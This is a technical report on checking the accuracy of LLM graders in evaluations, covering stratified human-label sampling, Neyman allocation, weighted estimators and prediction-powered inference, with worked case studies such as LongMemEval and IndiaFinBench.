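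Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule. With θ again standing for a system's true accuracy, the grader inflates its score by

b = (1 − specificity)(1 − θ) − (1 − sensitivity)θ,

which is the share of answers wrongly passed minus the share wrongly failed. The measured gap between two systems differs from the true gap by the difference between their values of b. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems, the gap merely shrinks, like the ten-point lead that appeared as six. If they differ, the order can reverse.

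Even a good grader can make an improvement look like a loss. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the new version of a system truly passes 65% of tasks, two points more than the old version. If the grader is three points less sensitive to correct answers from the new version, the two-point gain appears as a loss of a quarter of a point. The figures imply that the grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.85, which is good by the standards of the studies in this report. Running more tasks would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

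Two graders can agree on which system leads and both be wrong, so a second grader's agreement is weak reassurance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one grader put it 12.7 points behind and another 11.5. In mathematics, the models were almost exactly level, but the same graders put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. In biology, both graders were barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so these figures are extreme.

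One likely cause is that a grader and a system can make the same factual error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) scored models against a judge model's own answers to multiple-choice questions, so a wrong answer that matched the judge's counted as correct. Judges tended to inflate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. A grader with a reliable reference answer is less likely to make this mistake. When it has to rely on its own knowledge, it could wrongly pass a system from its own family more often than one from another family.

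A targeted check would catch some of this error, because people would find the mistakes on questions where the marks differ. It would miss the mistakes on questions where both answers were marked as passing or both as failing. Catching all of it requires labeling both answers to the same questions, whether or not the marks differ. Crayton did this to compare prompts, using a second language model as the reference instead of people. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims. The scorer matched the reference on 92% of a balanced sample of 288 responses. Its false-flag rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, although with only 48 responses per prompt, a test did not rule out equal rates.

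Crayton then relabelled 300 matched cases under each of four prompts. Telling a model that the user was confident in its knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points on the automatic scores, compared with a neutral request to reconsider. On the reference labels, the rise was 2.3 points and could have been zero. Two other comparisons kept their direction, one of them almost unchanged at about 16 points. Two models rated each of the 1,200 responses, which would be a lot of work for human experts.

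A team has less to check when answers are short. If A and B both answer "1947" to the same question, they are both right or both wrong, so the question cancels out, just as an agreement between two graders does. A team can set those questions aside with a simple text comparison. A joint pass can hide a difference only when A and B gave different answers, which is true of nearly all joint passes on a benchmark of essays or computer code.

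## Designing a sample that covers disputed and agreed items

A team can combine random and targeted checking by randomly sampling items the scorers disagree on and, separately, items they agree on. It sets the sampling rate for each group in advance, so that the disputed items get enough labels to test the comparison and the agreed ones get enough to reveal errors that the scorers share. Since the team knows every item's chance of selection, it can still weight the labels to estimate grader accuracy.

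The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the result that the check has to protect, such as "A beats B" or "the system scores at least 80%".
2. Recompute that result with the contested verdicts removed, and again with them flipped, to find the decisive items.
3. Define the strata using information that is already available, before anyone labels anything.
4. Divide the labels among the strata.
5. Make sure that the agreement stratum supplies enough control items to limit how many errors could be hidden there.
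6. Shuffle everything into one packet, and hide both the grader's verdict and the reason for selection from the people who label it.

### Finding the decisive items

Recomputing a result needs no human labels and sometimes shows that the grader has little effect on it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search to write the reference entries for 931 scientific papers. Each entry had nine fields, such as author, year and page numbers. A matching program graded every field that was missing or agreed with the published record. An LLM grader sorted the remaining 1,472 fields into three kinds of error: partly correct, copied from another paper, or made up.

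A person relabelled 521 fields that the grader had sorted, some of them from follow-up experiments, and agreed with the grader on only 80.4% of them (κ = 0.67). The grader's labels couldn't have changed the order of the models, because none of the three possible labels counted as correct. The order also stayed the same when Rao and Callison-Burch kept only the 94.1% of fields that needed no grader.

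The study also found that GPT-5 made up fields more often than the other two models, and this result depends much more on the grader. Of the 158 fields in the human sample that the grader labeled as made up, the person agreed on 98 and labeled 44 as partly correct, mostly because the person and the grader treated a wrong entry type differently. To check this result, a team would need to have people label more of the fields that the grader labeled as made up.

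Removing contested items can also make a result look safer than it is. GPT-5 got 81.4% of fields right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 80.4%. The matching program left 8.0% of GPT-5's fields and 5.8% of Claude's to the grader. Removing those fields removes only errors, and it removes more of GPT-5's than Claude's, so GPT-5's lead grows from one percentage point to about three.

A harsher test is to flip the verdicts on contested fields, since many were titles with small formatting differences that a more lenient reader might accept. If all of Claude's contested fields counted as correct and none of GPT-5's did, Claude would score 86.2%, ahead of GPT-5 but still behind Gemini 3 Flash at 88.9%. Claude's contested fields can therefore decide its comparison with GPT-5 but not with Gemini.

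The errors are unlikely to all favour one model, so it helps to count how many grades would have to change to erase the lead. Each model had about 7,700 applicable fields, so GPT-5's one-point lead is about 77 fields. Claude had roughly 450 contested fields, and upgrading one in six of them, with no upgrades for GPT-5, would erase the lead. A modest sample of human labels could show whether that is plausible.

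### Fixing the strata

When two scorers have marked every item, the obvious strata are the items they agree on and the items they disagree on. A team may also want a stratum for items near a pass mark or for items the grader couldn't decide. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing labels between answers that are truly correct and truly incorrect, but those groups can't serve as strata because nobody knows which group an answer belongs to until people have marked it.

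*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives an example of a validation sample stratified by model and grader score. To check each kind of score its grader assigns, the team drew 15 items from each of nine models, spread evenly across that score's possible values. This stops a model that produces many borderline answers from dominating the check. According to the paper, the resulting agreement figures describe the validation sample, which deliberately includes many borderline cases, and not the benchmark's ordinary output.

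The way a team selects disputed items can also handicap the graders it is testing. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), which studies whether models can write a realistic next message from a user, gave people two kinds of packet. One contained hard cases, made up of disagreements between two graders, GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4, plus some items on which graders agreed. The other followed the natural mix of items. On the main yes-or-no question, agreement with the human labels was as follows:

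| Grader | Hard cases | Natural mix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | not given |

The hard packet biases the comparison in favor of GPT-5.4 mini. Whenever nano and the full model disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so a packet full of these disagreements lowers their combined score. Mini's answers weren't used to select the items, so it could be right on all of them. The natural packet gives a fairer comparison, and mini still beats nano there by 15 points. The paper also reports a score of 90.5% for mini on the two packets combined, but that figure depends on how many hard cases the team chose to include.

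### Dividing the labels

The standard rule for dividing labels is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation, within that stratum, of the quantity the team wants to estimate. With L labels in total, stratum h receives

nₕ = L × NₕSₕ / Σ NⱼSⱼ,

where Nₕ is the number of items in the stratum and Sₕ is the standard deviation. To estimate grader accuracy, give each item a value of 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. Then Sₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), where pₕ is the grader's accuracy within the stratum. This is largest when the grader is right half the time. It is zero when the grader is always right or always wrong, because every label in the stratum would be the same.

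Labels may cost more in one stratum than in another. If a label in stratum h costs cₕ, the most precise design for a fixed budget makes nₕ proportional to NₕSₕ / √cₕ. The variance of the estimate is proportional to Σ Nₕ²Sₕ² / nₕ. At the best division, an extra dollar reduces this variance by the same amount whichever stratum it is spent in, so Nₕ²Sₕ² / (cₕnₕ²) must be equal across strata, and solving for nₕ gives the square root. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar square-root rule for dividing money between human labels and grader calls.

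Suppose a grader has marked 10,000 answers and a second scorer disagrees with it on 1,000 of them. A team can collect 200 labels, and guesses that the grader is right on 60% of the disputed answers and 95% of the agreed ones. The standard deviations of the grader's correctness are then 0.49 for disputed answers and 0.218 for agreed ones. Multiplying each by the number of answers in its group gives 490 and 1,961, a ratio of about one to four, so the team labels 40 disputed answers and 160 agreed ones.

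The allocation changes if the team wants to know which of the two scorers is more accurate. Each item then has the value +1, −1 or 0 described earlier. That value is 0 for every item in the agreement stratum, so the standard deviation there is 0 and the formula assigns all 200 labels to the disputed answers.

If the guesses are right, the standard errors in percentage points are as follows, ignoring the small correction for a finite pool:

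| Division of 200 labels | Disputed | Agreed | Error in grader accuracy | Error in difference between scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 180 | 1.97 | 2.23 |
| In proportion to size | 20 | 180 | 1.83 | 2.19 |
| Neyman, for accuracy | 40 | 160 | 1.73 | 1.55 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| Neyman, for the difference | 200 | 0 | no estimate | 0.69 |

An equal split estimates accuracy slightly less precisely than a simple random sample, because it leaves too few labels for the 90% of answers in the agreement stratum. A team that needs both accuracy and the difference might still choose it, because compared with the 40–160 design, it adds 0.3 points to the error in accuracy but cuts the error in the difference by almost 0.6 points.

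Higher labeling costs for disputed answers can shift the best sample toward agreed ones. If each disputed answer needs two people and an adjudicator, and so costs four times as much as an agreed one, the best design for accuracy on a budget of 200 ordinary labels has about 17 disputed answers and 132 agreed ones.

### When the guesses are wrong

Neyman allocation depends on standard deviations that the team has to guess before it has any labels. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* that with the true values, Neyman allocation is at least as precise as dividing labels in proportion to size, which is at least as precise as simple random sampling. With bad guesses, it can be less precise than both.

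In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared Neyman allocation with dividing labels among strata in proportion to their size. They used 19 question-answering systems, each with 1,000 answers that humans had already labelled. They divided the answers into ten strata by an automatic score, used the scores to guess how much the labels varied within each stratum, and revealed only 250 labels per system. Neyman allocation reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems, by 49.5% in the best case, but increased it by 71.7% in the worst case.

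The worst case was a stratum in which the automatic scorer rated every answer as almost certainly good. This made the guessed standard deviation tiny, so the rule cut the stratum from 25 labels to five, but people rejected 23% of its answers. Liu and colleagues recommend starting by dividing the labels among strata in proportion to their size.

Neyman allocation did better in other tests, but the gains were modest. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), dividing labels among strata in proportion to their size gave 91.4% of the mean squared error of a simple random sample, and an approximate Neyman rule gave 83.7%. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark into strata by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points when they divided the labels in proportion to size and 2.41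 points when they used Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. An equal split raised the error to 4.56 points because the strata were very uneven.

Jane Paik Kim also finds that avoiding a bad division of labels between strata matters more than finding the best one. Her example has two strata of 500 items, and the grader predicts human ratings well in the first and poorly in the second. With 33 labels in the first and 61 in the second, the estimate is as precise as one from 200 human ratings without a grader. A design with 150 and 45 labels is no more precise, but needs 195 labels instead of 94. The saving over labelling both strata at the same rate was at most 12.9% across the cases she examined, and barely 2% when the grader's performance differed only moderately between strata.

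A team can easily repeat the mistake that Liu and colleagues found if it assumes that two scorers who agree must be right, because it will then guess a standard deviation of zero for the agreement stratum and give it no labels. A small pilot sample that happens to contain no errors can cause the same problem. Choi and colleagues start with ten labels per stratum and use them to decide how to divide the rest. They add a small artificial count so that a stratum with no errors in its pilot still receives some of the remaining labels. For example, adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to ten correct verdicts gives an accuracy of 11/12 and a standard deviation of 0.28.

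A pilot adds a complication because its labels influence how many more the team collects in each stratum. When Liu and colleagues pooled pilot and later labels in the ordinary way, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

### How many control items to include

Neyman allocation sets the number of control items when the goal is a precise accuracy figure. If most labels go to disputed items instead, the team can choose the number of controls by calculating how high the error rate in the agreement stratum could still be if the controls turn up no errors.

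If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n random controls is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives the 95% upper bound:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no errors in 60 controls, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is 4.9%. It is a little lower than the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, 6.0%, because that interval is two-sided. Lowering the bound to 2% takes 149 controls without an error, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. With one error in 60 controls, the bound is 7.7%.

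In Kohli's study, 29 of the 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong. A random sample of 60 of those verdicts would contain five or six errors on average, so 60 controls would easily have exposed the shared errors. Even if the true error rate is only 2%, 60 controls have a 70% chance of containing at least one error. A team that needs a low upper bound on the error rate should therefore plan for a few errors and take a larger sample.

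The number of agreed items to check depends on how many hidden errors it would take to change the result. In the earlier comparison of two systems, errors among the 600 joint passes could reverse A's lead only if the grader had wrongly passed A on more than 3.3% of them. A bound of 4.9% is too high to rule that out. The team would need to check 89 of A's answers from the joint passes and find no errors. It should also check some of B's answers to the 280 questions that both systems failed, because B could gain on A if the grader wrongly failed some of them.

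### Hiding the verdict and the reason for selection

Control items are only useful if the people labelling them can't tell them apart from the disputed ones. Labellers who know which items are disputed may look harder for mistakes in those and barely check the ones the graders agreed on. Putting all the items in one random order under neutral ID numbers removes most of the clues. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, a script with a fixed random seed selected the items, and the experts' sheets omitted the model's name and the grader's label.

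*RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that detect anomalies in images, had five experts check a random sample of 370 graded answers. They saw the reference answer, the model's answer, and the grader's score and explanation, and marked whether they agreed with the score. The team chose this format to reduce the experts' mental effort, and tried to limit anchoring by using experts who had not worked on the questions. But the experts still saw the score, which is the main source of anchoring. An expert who is unsure can accept it, so agreement may be higher than if the experts had marked the answers blind.

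### The LongMemEval grading check

Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) put nearly all of this into practice in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*. They studied a chat assistant that keeps summaries of old conversations and can restore the original passages when a question needs more detail. A filter was meant to reduce the amount of text the assistant had to read. It used BM25 to score each passage by how well its words matched the question, and rejected passages that scored below a cutoff. Across 75 questions, the filter changed only one prompt and saved 0.096% of the input.

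The cutoff depends on a few grades. A passage counted as helpful if restoring it alone turned a wrong answer into a right one, so each decision required grading the answer both with and without the passage. The team set the cutoff at the third-lowest score among the helpful passages in a calibration sample. A wrong grade on one of the lowest-scoring helpful passages could move the cutoff, while a wrong grade on a high-scoring one usually would not.

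The first grader was the same model that had written the answers, and it had apparently accepted four replies that gave no answer at all. The team therefore had a newer model regrade all 877 distinct answers, which changed 94 grades and left five answers unresolved. To check this second grading, two people marked a packet with three parts:

- a simple random sample of 100 of the 877 answers;
- all five unresolved answers;
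- 27 answers that could move a cutoff, covering 18 low-scoring helpful passages from nine questions (18 answers with a passage restored and nine without).

Seven answers belonged to more than one part, so the shuffled packet contained 125. The two people worked independently. They saw the question, the reference answer, the response and the marking instructions, but not why an answer was in the packet. They then discussed the 22 answers on which they had differed, still without seeing the automated grade. Leaving out answers on which either side gave no definite grade, their settled grades compare with the automated ones like this:

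| Part of the packet | Comparisons | Matches | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 99 | 92 | 92.9% | 0.805 |
| Additional targeted answers | 21 | 14 | 66.7% | not given |
| Whole packet | 120 | 106 | 88.3% | 0.705 |

The 92.9% is an estimate for all 877 answers, with a 95% Wilson interval from 86% to 97%. The 88.3% would have been lower if the team had included more of the difficult answers, so it isn't an estimate for any natural group. The grader did much worse on the targeted answers, but people also found them hard. Before their discussion, the two human graders agreed on only 14 of the 24 that both had marked definitely.

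Five disagreements came from a single question. Each time, the assistant reported finding nothing relevant, then gave generic tips that contained the reference answer. The automated grader marked these replies correct, but the human graders marked them incorrect.

Knight and colleagues then recalculated the cutoffs with the human grades. With the automated grades, the BM25 filter let through 1,082 of 1,192 passages. Substituting human grades only where people had graded both answers for a passage lowered this to 1,071. Accepting the five disputed replies brought it back to 1,082, and a stricter reading of one other case lowered it to 1,031. A human grade on an answer written without any restored passage also affects every other passage for that question. When the team applied those changes to the other passages, the filter let through between 1,037 and 1,075.

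The main result barely changed when human grades replaced the automated ones. Under every version of the human grades, the BM25 filter changed at most two of the 75 prompts, because the assistant's limited reading window had already excluded nearly all the passages the filter would reject. An alternative filter, which used an embedding model to compare meanings, changed 20 prompts with the automated grades and between 8 and 19 with the human grades, so a claim about that filter would have depended much more on the grading.

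The 27 targeted answers test for errors in only one direction: whether low-scoring passages that the grader called helpful really were. A low-scoring passage wrongly marked unhelpful in both gradings could enter the packet only through the random sample. This gap does little harm to the main result, because counting another low-scoring passage as helpful would usually lower the cutoff, and the filter would then remove even less.

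The study also reports that the assistant was equally accurate with and without the BM25 filter, but this result depends on one grade. The filter changed the prompt for only one question, which asked how long someone had watched comedy specials before first performing. The assistant correctly answered "two months" without the filter and answered "three months" with it. The first grader rejected "three months", which put the unfiltered version ahead by 48 questions to 47. The second grader accepted it because the marking instructions allow an error of one month, and the two versions tied at 50. A random sample of 100 of the 877 answers has only an 11% chance of including the "three months" answer.

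## Estimating grader accuracy from a stratified sample

A stratified sample like this contains a larger share of disputed answers than the population does, so the match rate across all its labels understates the grader's accuracy. To correct for this, a team computes the grader's accuracy within each stratum and averages the results, weighting each by its stratum's share of the population.

### The estimator and its error

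Suppose there are N answers, Nₕ of them in stratum h. People label nₕ randomly chosen answers from that stratum, and the grader's verdict matches the human label on a share pₕ. The estimated accuracy is

Â = Σ (Nₕ/N) × pₕ.

In the earlier design with 1,000 answers, people label all 100 disputed answers and 100 of the 900 agreed ones. If the grader is right on 60 of the disputed answers and 95 of the labeled agreed ones, pooling the labels gives 155/200, or 77.5%. The stratified estimate is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.95, or 91.5%. According to Liu and colleagues, such an estimate is unbiased if the team fixes the number of labels for each stratum before seeing any human labels and then samples answers at random within each stratum.

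Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the variance of such an estimate as

Var(Â) = Σ (Nₕ/N)² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × Sₕ²/nₕ,

where Sₕ² is the variance of the grader's correctness within the stratum. A team can estimate it from the labels as pₕ(1 − pₕ) × nₕ/(nₕ − 1).

The factor 1 − nₕ/Nₕ is the finite-population correction. It is zero when people have labelled the whole stratum, because nothing remains to be estimated there. In the example, people labelled all the disputed answers, so the standard error of 1.9 percentage points comes entirely from the agreed ones.

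The correction doesn't change the best way to divide the labels among strata. Morikawa and colleagues show that it subtracts the same amount from the variance under any allocation. Neyman allocation therefore still applies, unless it would assign a stratum more labels than the stratum has items.

### Weights for unequal chances

The same estimate can be written item by item. Let aᵢ be 1 if the verdict on item i matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't, and let πᵢ be the item's chance of selection. Then

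Â = (1/N) × Σ aᵢ/πᵢ,

with the sum running over the labelled items. In the example, each disputed label has a weight of 1 and each agreed label a weight of 9, so the estimate is (60 × 1 + 95 × 9)/1,000, which is again 91.5%.

The weighted form also works when the chances of selection differ within a stratum. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) used it to estimate how much US foundations and charities give universities for research. Three language models and a rule-based program classified 121,070 short descriptions of grants. The language models' votes defined six strata, and within each stratum a description's chance of selection was proportional to the grant money behind it. Three people then read a sample of 651 descriptions.

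Some of the sampled descriptions had a selection chance of about 0.00016, and therefore a weight of more than 6,000, which makes some of the weighted figures imprecise. Two of the readers agreed on whether a description named research for 84% of the sampled texts. Weighted to represent all texts, their agreement is 82%, but the 95% interval runs from 66% to 96% because a few small grants have very large weights. Weighted by dollars, their agreement is 94%, with an interval from 91% to 96%. The sample therefore gives much more precise estimates by dollars than by number of texts.

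A sample chosen to compare two graders has the same problem when a team uses it to measure their accuracy.

### The IndiaFinBench adjudication

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) provides a real example using IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation that twelve models answered. A string-matching program scored the answers first. Gemini 2.5 Flash and phi4-mini, a much smaller model, then regraded the same 874 of the answers it had rejected, and they agreed on 698. Pall adjudicated 174 disagreements, siding with Gemini on 99 (56.9%) and with phi4-mini on 75 (43.1%). Pall also marked 64 control items and agreed with the existing verdict on 57 (89.1%).

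The 698 agreements and 174 disagreements add up to 872, not 874. Pall re-ran some of phi4-mini's verdicts after drawing the sample, which probably explains the difference. The calculations below use the 174 disagreements that existed when Pall drew the sample and count the remaining 700 as agreements.

The paper's appendix shows that the 64 controls are eight groups of eight. Three groups, or 24 controls, are rejected answers on which Gemini and phi4-mini agreed. Another 24 are answers that string matching had accepted, which Gemini never graded, and the last 16 come from a yes-or-no task that neither grader marked. Gemini's accuracy therefore can't be estimated by treating all 64 controls as a sample of those agreements, which would give about 83%.

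Only 24 controls are therefore relevant to the 700 agreements. The endorsement rates that Pall gives imply that 20 of them were right:

| Task | Agreed answers | Controls endorsed | Disputed answers | Sided with Gemini | Sided with phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory interpretation | 268 | 7 of 8 | 59 | 30 | 29 |
| Numerical reasoning | 280 | 6 of 8 | 68 | 44 | 24 |
| Temporal reasoning | 152 | 7 of 8 | 47 | 25 | 22 |
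| Total | 700 | 20 of 24 | 174 | 99 | 75 |

Pall doesn't turn these counts into an overall accuracy for either grader, and warns that the sample was not a random draw for that purpose. A rough calculation is still possible if the 24 controls can stand for all the agreements. Each numerical control then represents 35 answers, each regulatory one 33.5 and each temporal one 19. The estimated number of correct agreements is 268 × 7/8 + 280 × 6/8 + 152 × 7/8, or 577.5. Adding the disputed answers that each grader got right gives:

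| | Pooled over 198 labels | Weighted to 874 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.1% | 77.4% |
| phi4-mini | 48.0% | 74.7% |

Pooling understates the accuracy of both graders because disputed answers make up 88% of the relevant labels but only 20% of the population. It also inflates the gap between the graders from 2.7 to 12.1 points.

### A precise gap and an imprecise accuracy

The weighted accuracy figures have a standard error of about 6.7 points, so the 95% interval for Gemini is roughly 64% to 91%. All of the sampling error comes from the 24 controls. A simple random sample of fewer than 40 of the 874 answers would have measured Gemini's accuracy as precisely as these 198 labels.

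The gap between the graders, however, is almost fully counted rather than estimated. Gemini was right on 24 more of the disputed answers than the other grader, and 24/874 is 2.7 percentage points. Even if two disagreements went unlabelled, they could change the gap by only 0.2 points.

This precision applies only to these 874 answers. If Pall wanted to know which grader would do better on new answers of the same kind, the finite-population correction would no longer be appropriate, because the 874 would themselves be a sample. The standard error of the gap would then be at least 1.5 points, and a 95% interval would include zero. The standard error would probably be larger than 1.5 points, since twelve models answered the same questions and many questions came from the same documents.

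Neyman allocation for estimating accuracy would have put about 180 of the 238 labels on agreements and 58 on disagreements, given the estimated accuracy of 82.5% on agreed answers. The standard error of Gemini's accuracy would have fallen from 6.7 points to about 2.2. But the standard error of the gap between the two graders would have been about 2.1 points, nearly as large as the gap, so Pall's allocation was the right one for comparing them.

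There was also room for a cheap improvement. Morikawa and colleagues show that one extra label in stratum h reduces the variance in proportion to

Nₕ²Sₕ² / [nₕ(nₕ + 1)].

By this rule, the next label should have gone to a numerical answer on which the graders agreed. It would have cut the variance of the accuracy estimate by about 7%. Another label on a disputed answer would not have reduced the variance, because Pall had already adjudicated those answers.

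Checking every disagreement also puts an upper limit on the grader's accuracy. Pall found 75 errors by Gemini among the disputed answers, so its accuracy on the 874 can't be higher than 91.4%. An earlier audit had checked 28 of Gemini's verdicts and confirmed 17 of 20 on numerical questions, all five on regulatory interpretation and all three on temporal reasoning. Weighting those results by task gives 94.0%, which is above the limit. The audit checked only eight verdicts outside the numerical questions, so it could easily have missed errors there.

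### Answers with no chance of selection

The 77.4% figure depends on how Pall drew the 24 controls, which is not entirely clear from the appendix. The appendix describes them as cases where both graders "concur an item is wrong". If that is literally true, none of the controls came from the answers that both graders marked correct.

Gemini marked 685 of the 874 answers correct, and phi4-mini disagreed with Gemini on at most 176 answers in total, so both graders marked at least 509 answers correct. If none of these 509 could enter the sample, no weighting can correct the estimate, and Gemini's accuracy could lie anywhere in a range at least 58 percentage points wide.

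The gap of 2.7 points would still be sound, since agreements cancel whether or not anyone has labelled them.

These figures describe the graders' accuracy only on answers that string matching rejected, not on IndiaFinBench as a whole. The 874 answers are about a fifth of the 4,128 that the three tasks produced. Phi4-mini graded all 4,128, and two of Pall's three scoring rules depend on its verdicts. But none of the eight control groups contains answers that string matching accepted and phi4-mini rejected, so the adjudication can't establish phi4-mini's overall accuracy.

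### The second adjudication

Since Pall had built the benchmark and adjudicated the answers alone, two acquaintances also marked 62 of the 174 disputed answers. They couldn't see which model had written each answer, how the graders had marked it or how the other person had marked it. They agreed on 51 of the 62 (82.3%, κ = 0.65). One agreed with Pall on 87.1% (κ = 0.74) and the other on 82.3% (κ = 0.65). Temporal questions were the hardest, and any two of the three people agreed on only 62.5% of those answers.

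On these 62 answers, Pall sided with Gemini 32 times and with phi4-mini 30 times. One acquaintance split them 32 to 30 and the other 33 to 29. All three splits are closer than Pall's overall split of 99 to 75. Since Pall's own split is also close on this subset, the difference comes from which answers were in it rather than who marked them.

The second adjudication makes it unlikely that Pall's judgements are idiosyncratic, but Gemini's lead over phi4-mini is still not secure. Changing one human label on a disputed answer moves the gap by two answers, because one grader loses a point and the other gains it. Twelve changes in phi4-mini's favour, or 7% of the 174, would erase the lead. Each acquaintance disagreed with Pall on at least 13% of the answers they both judged. Those disagreements could reverse the result only if they favoured phi4-mini on balance, and on this subset they didn't.

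### Correcting a score with sensitivity and specificity

Teams often measure grader accuracy to help estimate what they want to publish, the share of a system's answers that people would call correct. They can use human labels to correct the estimate of that share directly.

Lee and colleagues use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It takes the earlier equation for the grader's average score and solves it for the true accuracy θ:

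θ̂ = (p̂ + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where p̂ is the share of answers that the grader marks correct. With the earlier sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, a measured score of 60% becomes (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 50%.

In practice the team has to estimate both rates from human labels. If m₁ of the labelled answers are truly correct and m₀ are truly incorrect, and the grader has marked n answers, the variance is approximately

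Var(θ̂) = [p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

The denominator can make the corrected estimate less precise than one based on human labels alone. Suppose the grader has marked so many answers that only the human labels limit precision, and people label 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the team ignored the grader and reported the share of 200 random answers that people marked correct, the standard error would be 3.5 points.

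Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score does better than the human labels alone. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where the true accuracy is 50%. A weaker grader adds more noise through the correction than it removes.

The method assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled answers as on the rest, but the proportion of correct answers can differ between the two groups. A team can therefore reuse labels from an older and easier test set if the assumption holds across both sets. It may not hold, since easy answers can also be easier to grade. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly accounts for such differences by dividing answers into equally large strata according to the grader's confidence and fitting its statistical model to the data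 in each.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference takes a more direct route. It starts with the grader's score on all the answers and adds the average error found in the labelled sample:

θ̂ = (average verdict on all answers) + (average of human label − verdict on the labelled answers).

The human label and the grader's verdict are each 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". In the running example, the grader wrongly passes 15% of all answers and wrongly fails 5%. The average of human label minus verdict is −10 points, so the correction lowers the score from 60% to 50%. With 200 random labels and a very large number of graded answers, the corrected score has a standard error of 3.1 points.

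A later version called PPI++ multiplies the verdicts by a number λ in both parts of the formula:

θ̂ = λ × (average verdict on all answers) + (average of human label − λ × verdict on the labelled answers).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate that uses only the human labels. When there are many graded answers, the best λ is the covariance of the labels and verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts. Here that is 0.15/0.24, or 0.625, which lowers the standard error to 2.8 points.

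When a grader returns only "correct" or "incorrect", a simpler method gives the same result. It treats the two verdicts as strata and estimates the share of truly correct answers in each. In the example, people accept 75% of the answers that the grader passed and 12.5% of those it failed, so the estimate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125, or 50%. The standard error with 200 labels is again 2.8 points. This equivalence helps explain why Liu and colleagues found that score correction added little once they had stratified their samples finely by the automatic score.

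Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply the correction separately in each stratum, with its own λ, and add the results in proportion to stratum size:

θ̂ = Σ (Nₕ/N) × [λₕ × (average verdict in stratum h) + (average of human label − λₕ × verdict on the labelled answers in stratum h)].

Their example is a grader that can reliably check the capital of France but not the best way to cook a hamburger. λ can be close to 1 for the first kind of question, so that the method relies heavily on the grader's verdicts, and close to 0 for the second. The method needs the true size of each stratum and a random sample from each, but the sampling rates can differ. If the answers are stratified by verdict, every answer in a stratum has the same verdict, so the two λ terms cancel and leave the ordinary stratified average of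 human labels.

### Correcting a lead

The same method can correct the difference between two systems' scores, which usually decides the published result. For each question, the team calculates system A's score minus system B's, once with people's grades and once with the grader's, then subtracts the grader's difference from the people's. If the grader passed both systems but people passed only B, the grader's difference is 0, the people's is −1, and the correction is −1.

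In the earlier example, people confirmed every verdict behind A's lead of 20 questions. But on questions where the grader passed both answers, it had wrongly passed 30 of A's answers and six of B's. Correcting these undetected errors puts B ahead by four.

Suppose the team labels both answers to 100 of the 880 questions with equal marks. The average correction on those questions is −24/880, and multiplying it by 880 correctly turns A's lead of 20 into a deficit of 4. However, if the hidden errors fall on different questions, the standard error is about 17 questions, so a 95% interval would run from B leading by 37 to A leading by 29.

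So 200 extra labels remove the bias on average and show that the apparent lead of 20 is uncertain, but they don't establish which system is better.

### The doubly robust estimator

Jane Paik Kim's two-stage design allows every answer to have its own chance of selection. For each answer, let mᵢ be a prediction of the human label based on the grader's verdict and anything else the team knows, and let yᵢ be the human label itself. An unlabelled answer contributes mᵢ to the total, while a labelled one contributes

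mᵢ + (yᵢ − mᵢ)/πᵢ.

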